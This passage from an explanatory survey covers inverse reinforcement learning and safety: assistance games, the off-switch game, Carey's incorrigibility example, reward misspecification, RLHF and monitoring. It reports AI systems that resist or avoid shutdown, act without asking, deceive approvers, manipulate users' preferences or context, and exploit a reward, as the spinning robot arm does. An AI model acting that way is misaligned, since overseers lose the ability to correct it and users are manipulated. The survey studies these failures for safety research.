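The amount of data these methods need depends heavily on the behavioural model. One example is a problem with 100 states and five actions, where each recorded journey has at least a 10% chance of visiting any given state. If the demonstrator is optimal, Lazzati and Metelli's theorem guarantees the exact centroid with 95% confidence from 76 journeys. If the demonstrator is noisy, follows the soft model and takes every action at least 5% of the time, guaranteeing each reward to within 0.1 takes about 36 million journeys,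 though fewer may be enough in practice.

Computing the centroid takes almost no time because the analyst only counts choices and takes logarithms, but so far the method works only when the analyst can list every state. BROIL is fast once it has a posterior, but computing the posterior with Bayesian IRL usually requires solving the planning problem again for each reward function considered. Brown and colleagues name this as an obstacle to using their method for complex control tasks.

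A cautious policy performs worse than it could whenever the reward function it guards against is false. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. MOCI, from Shah and colleagues, made a similar error when it marked harmless, unvisited squares as forbidden. How much performance to give up depends on the stakes and can't be inferred from the recorded behaviour.

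Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from simulated demonstrators or from proofs. The divide-and-conquer work involved human designers, but it tested rewards they wrote for robots, not rewards inferred from how people live. None of these studies inferred rewards from real people and then checked whether those rewards predicted what the same people did after their circumstances changed, as Todd and Wolpin did with the Mexican school subsidy. Researchers could run such a test during a long motorway closure by fitting each method to drivers' earlier trips and checking whether their actual detours fall within the range of behaviour it predicts.

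## Whether safety can rest on an inferred reward

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, recommends building machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. He argues that such a machine has a reason to let people correct it or switch it off, because it might be wrong about what they want. If this argument works, a machine doesn't need an accurate reward function to be safe, as long as it is suitably unsure of the one it has.

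### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalized the idea as what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a number θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it watches the person. If it infers that the person wants coffee, it should fetch them coffee, whereas a robot simply given the inferred reward function would want coffee itself.

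The game also gives the person a reason to teach. In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the person makes what they like best, they make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth only 45.9 to this person. If the person instead makes one of each, the two items are worth 1.00, but a robot that interprets this choice correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50.

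Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour when they know a machine is learning from them. Most IRL methods instead assume that people act as if nobody were watching. The best joint behaviour is also hard to compute, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution only for games in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

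### The off-switch argument

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used an assistance game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or forbid it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the argument with an example from Russell, in which an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60.

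| What the assistant does | Expected value to Alice |
|---|---|
| Books the hotel | 10 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Asks first | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 |

Asking is best because Alice forbids exactly the bookings that would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person chooses rationally, asking is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

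The advantage of asking shrinks as the assistant learns more about Alice's reward. If it thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, the expected value is 40 for booking and 40.5 for asking. An assistant that is certain of Alice's reward gains nothing by asking, and does worse by asking if she might answer wrongly. IRL methods that return a single reward function, with no measure of uncertainty, put an assistant in this position. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when people are only partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

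Neth calculates how often Alice can err before the assistant stops asking her. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε to the confident assistant, so it books without asking if she errs more than about 1.2% of the time. For the less confident assistant, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so it asks unless she errs more than 31% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and other kinds of irrationality.

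A machine can be right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Neth answers that this is reassuring only if the machine's prior over reward functions is reasonable. Russell's proposal was attractive because nobody knows how to write down the right reward function, but writing down the right prior is presumably just as hard.

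Designers can't solve this by making the machine extremely uncertain, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of value grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Risk-averse planning, which protects against some errors in the reward, may also weaken the incentive to ask. Neth points out that a machine that gives extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes avoids new evidence because it might be misleading.

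The argument also assumes that asking has no downside and that the person knows everything the machine knows. For the confident assistant, asking is worth only 0.5 more than booking, so it wouldn't ask if the interruption were worth −1 to Alice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side has private information. In its example, an assistant can run code to delete a user's files. The user knows which operating system the computer has, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

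| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old system | 3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by allowing the code only on the new system, which gives an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even a perfectly rational user is better off with an assistant that sometimes gives them no chance to stop it. Garber and colleagues also proved that giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less often.

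### A mistake the machine doesn't consider

In all these examples, the machine's list of possible rewards includes the true one. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a programming mistake can remove the true reward from the list, and so remove the machine's incentive to obey.

In his example, a plan gives the person a reward of 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while a safe alternative always gives 1. Both values of θ are equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot calculates that the plan gives either 2 or 54. This robot is uncertain about θ, but it prefers the plan either way, so nothing the person does can change its choice. The mistake coincides with θ being 1 in 5% of cases, which lowers the person's average reward by 2.5. The other 95% of cases give at most 2 each and so raise the average by at most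 1.9. The robot therefore does more harm than good on average, whatever orders it receives.

Carey compares this with a robot that programmers have hard-coded to obey a shutdown command. The person orders the safe alternative first. A working robot complies, for a reward of 1. A faulty robot starts on the plan and the person switches it off, for a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.9. But this protection fails if the robot can avoid situations where the command works. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. Giving it a reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down leaves it indifferent, so even a trivial gain from avoiding the switch would make it do so.

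Milli and colleagues argued in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) that a robot can serve an imperfect person better by disobeying some orders. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a disagreement about whether such disobedience is a feature or a bug. Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard in case the robot's model is wrong. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying every order permanently.

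This safeguard catches only mistakes that affect the predictions. Carey describes a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly during the trial, and afterwards always takes the bad action. The impatient person from the section on wrong models would cause a similar failure, because an analyst who assumes the wrong discount factor still predicts the person's choices exactly.

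*Human Control* (2023) states four conditions that together ensure that a robot in an assistance game shuts down when it should. The robot must know the person's values from its observations, be able to control whether it shuts down, and know what the person has observed. The person must never request a shutdown unnecessarily. The first condition requires accurate inference, which uncertainty was supposed to make less important. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that still works when the prior or the reward function is wrong.

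### Good predictions from the wrong values

Mistakes like these can occur without a typing error. In an essay on IRL with wrong models, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who has nine days to write a tedious paper and relaxes until the last one. An optimal worker would write it immediately or never, so after six days of waiting, a program that assumes noisy optimality infers with high confidence that the person cares less about the paper than about avoiding the work. A machine that acted on this inference might cancel the paper. When the person writes it, the program attributes the behavior on all nine days to noise and returns roughly to its initial estimate. A program that also considers hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the person not caring.

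Long plans are especially easy to misread. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions. A model with the right goal that mispredicts two days is only 98% accurate, so an analyst who goes by accuracy chooses the wrong model. That model fails badly if a shortcut to the goal appears, because it predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task.

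A new situation would expose the error in that case, but Steinhardt and Evans also describe a case where it wouldn't. Bob is a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations. But most people would not want a machine to help Bob by offering him cigarettes at random moments. They use their own experience of people to separate his addiction from his values, and an IRL program doesn't have that experience unless somebody supplies it.

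Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, made the general argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an analyst with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The analyst could predict the person perfectly but would still have to decide which actions were mistakes, because a perfect prediction includes the mistakes. Building a machine that does better than people, rather than one that only imitates them, requires making that decision. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a formal counterpart to this argument.

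The most developed reply is to add assumptions about how people make mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people use their limited time and memory sensibly. A program would then treat a hasty choice as weaker evidence of what someone values than a choice made after long thought. Steinhardt and Evans mention the similar idea that people's choices after sufficient reflection indicate their true values, but say it is still difficult to turn this into a practical and safe algorithm. Reflection alone may also not be enough, since Bob may have thought about smoking for years and still be in denial.

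### Why small errors matter more for capable systems

People often act on mistaken ideas of what others want, usually without much damage, partly because they consider few options. Suppose an inferred reward function rates one plan in 1,000 above all the sound ones, although that plan would be a disaster. A person who compares five random plans has about a 0.5% chance of meeting such a plan. A machine that compares 10,000 using the same reward function has a 99.995% chance of meeting at least one, and then chooses it. Tien and colleagues' simulated robot arm, which spun very fast to collect a tiny bonus for speed, found its bad plan by searching through many options.

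Capable systems may also do things nobody could do before. A navigation system doesn't need to know whether a commuter enjoys rain, because it can't change the weather. But Russell imagines a machine whose plan to stop climate change would turn the sky permanently orange. Nobody has had to choose between a blue sky and an orange one, so behaviour offers no direct evidence of how much people would mind. Neth stresses that such changes may be impossible to undo, whereas a commuter who takes a bad route can take another the next day.

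Human writing is also evidence of what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that language models seem to learn from text how people use words like "helpful" and "harmful". A system trained on human writing could know that people like blue skies without observing a relevant choice. But writing is behaviour too, so a machine still needs a model of how what people write relates to what they want.

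### Whether people have a reward function to find

All of this assumes that each person has a true reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a reward function at best approximates what a person values, even when the analyst makes no mistakes.

One reason is that preferences can be incomplete. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they risk severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. If the options were equally good, a small pay rise in one country would decide the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. A reward function gives each option a number, so it must rank one higher or treat them as equal. If people in this position split evenly between the two countries, an analyst using the softmax rule would infer equal rewards and wrongly predict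 that a modest pay rise in one country would decide the choice for all but the noisiest choosers.

People also base their preferences on reasons. If someone prefers one film to another because it is funnier, that reason helps to predict what they will think of a third film, but a number for each film doesn't include it. Rewards that depend only on the current state and action also have trouble representing commitments such as keeping a promise, because the value of an action depends on what the person said earlier. An analyst can add the promise to the state, but has to know that it matters.

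People's preferences can also change, partly in response to what an AI system does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process to model this as a changing reward function. Suppose a viewer gets a reward of 3 from an evening of documentaries and 1 from an evening of short clips, but after a month of clips would get 5 from clips and 1 from documentaries. Steering them towards clips gives them 2 less per evening by their original tastes, but 4 more by their later ones. An analyst who applied IRL to the later behaviour would conclude that the system had served the viewer well. The paper shows that existing alignment methods may reward questionable influence of this kind.

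A similar problem affects machines that move between tasks. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 10 for correcting a user's spelling and 2 for helping with their taxes. If it maximises its total reward over time, it has a reason to persuade the user to ask about spelling. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this an incentive to manipulate the context. An off switch doesn't remove the incentive, because a user whose wishes the machine has changed may see no reason to use it.

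Despite these objections, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't recommend abandoning reward functions. In narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people usually know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort, so a single number for each option is a reasonable summary. It is also more compact than a list of every comparison a person would make, which would be enormous and give little guidance in new situations. Alternatives that use several numbers or describe sequences of events can express more, but any representation has to balance how much it can express against how easily a program can learn and use it. Even an approximation can be useful. For the Mexican school subsidy, Todd and Wolpin's model forecast girls' attendance well, although few parents could have said what a year of school was worth to them in pesos.

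### Whose preferences count

A system that serves many people also has to combine what they want. Adding their inferred rewards can fail because behaviour reveals only the ratio of each person's reward to the noise in their choices. Suppose one commuter takes the motorway on 95% of days, and two others take the back road on 80%. With a noise scale of 1 for everybody, the motorway's inferred advantages are 2.94, −1.39 and −1.39, which add up to 0.17. A machine that maximises the total would send all three by the motorway. But the first commuter may choose more consistently without caring more. If all three care equally, the total favours the back road.

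People may also try to influence the reward a robot infers. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to machines that serve several people, who may therefore act strategically. They study a game in which people first choose options for themselves, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. People are less tempted to mislead the robot in this game because they would have to choose options they like less.

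Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject adding up preferences as the goal. They would prefer many AI systems, each following standards for its role that the people affected have agreed on. This would keep the most consistent commuter's preferences from accidentally counting more than the others'. But people would still have to agree on the standards, which their conflicting preferences would make difficult.

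### How current AI systems learn what people want

Today's general AI assistants do not mainly rely on IRL in the strict sense. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the dominant method as pretraining on large amounts of data, then imitating good answers, then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kalra and colleagues (2026) also call RLHF one of the most popular methods. RLHF uses the softmax rule to fit a reward model to preference comparisons.

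The rule is the same as in much of IRL, but it describes different behaviour. IRL has to explain how a person acts over time, which requires assumptions about their foresight, patience and the dynamics of their environment. To make a comparison, people only have to judge, so they can evaluate things they couldn't do themselves. But their judgements show what looks good to them. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that people can mistakenly approve of unhelpful answers, which rewards deception. Judges also usually answer a narrow question, such as how well a response follows instructions, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect reward models to be poor guides outside that context.

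RLHF also gives an assistant little reason to maintain uncertainty about what its user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues tested an alternative, an assistance game, in a version of Minecraft. The assistant helps a player build a house without seeing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans the player is following. In a study with real players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human.

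To train the assistant, the researchers needed a model of how players behave. They compared several models with recordings of five people. The table shows some of the results for people playing alone.

| Model of the player | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | Share of the house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser that plans ahead | 6.85 | 100% |
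| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The first model approximates Boltzmann rationality, the standard assumption in IRL, and its predictions were by far the worst. Combining imitation with planning produced a model that predicted well and built at a human pace, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the final assistant. This result is encouraging for assistance games, but it doesn't answer Carey's objection, because the assistant's training used the correct rule for scoring a house and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. The researchers leave applying the method to language models for future work.

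Researchers have also used this kind of inference to work out language models' objectives from their behaviour. Murthy and colleagues fitted the three-weight politeness model from the cake experiment to language models' answers. Versions of the language models that reasoned before answering put more weight on truth than on kindness.

They also followed eight training runs, combining two base models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights changed most during the first quarter of training. The choice of base model seemed to affect the final weights more than the choice of feedback did, although the researchers had picked two very different sets of feedback. The inferred weights therefore can't simply be the objective that developers set in the last stage of training.

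The method could help developers notice when training makes a language model too eager to please. On answers not used for fitting, its average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. But the researchers chose the cognitive model's three goals in advance, so if a language model chose its replies for some other reason, the method would still describe them as a mixture of truth, kindness and appearances.

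### Four uses and the reliability they need

How accurate an inferred reward has to be depends on what people do with it.

| Use | What the reward has to get right | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what people will do | How choices respond to the changes that occur | A wrong forecast, which later behaviour can expose |
| Proposing actions for approval | Which options are worth considering | A rejected proposal, if the person can recognise a bad one |
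| Monitoring another system | Which actions are harmful, including rare ones | A false alarm or a missed harm |
| Serving as a machine's sole objective | How every plan the machine can find compares with the others | Whatever the machine's chosen plan does |

Prediction is the least demanding use of an inferred reward, because a model can predict behavior well even if it is wrong about what people value. A city's traffic forecast could assume that Bob values his smoking breaks, and it would be just as accurate if he wished he could quit.

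The machine's proposals need to be good on average, but not every time, because the person can reject bad ones. For example, a traveller can ignore a suggested road that they know is flooded. This protection weakens when the machine has more information than the person, as in the file-deletion example, or when it searches so widely that the proposals that look best are the most likely to mislead the person.

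Monitoring is difficult because harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Of every 10,000 actions, it flags about 101, of which on average only 0.9 are harmful. A monitor is also little use if it relies on the same inferred reward as the system it monitors. It would score the robot arm's spinning highly because it uses the same reward that led the arm to spin. A monitor with different data and a different behavioural model is more likely to detect such a failure, even if its reward function is no more accurate overall.

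When an inferred reward is a machine's only objective, nothing else checks its choices. The machine compares untried plans, chooses the one that scores highest and has no reason to stop if the score is wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let a system optimise a single reward only if its task is narrow and its reach limited. A badly learned reward can still cause harm in such a system, but is unlikely to cause it far beyond the task. For more powerful systems, Carey's example is a reason to install an off switch that doesn't depend on the machine's estimate of what people want.
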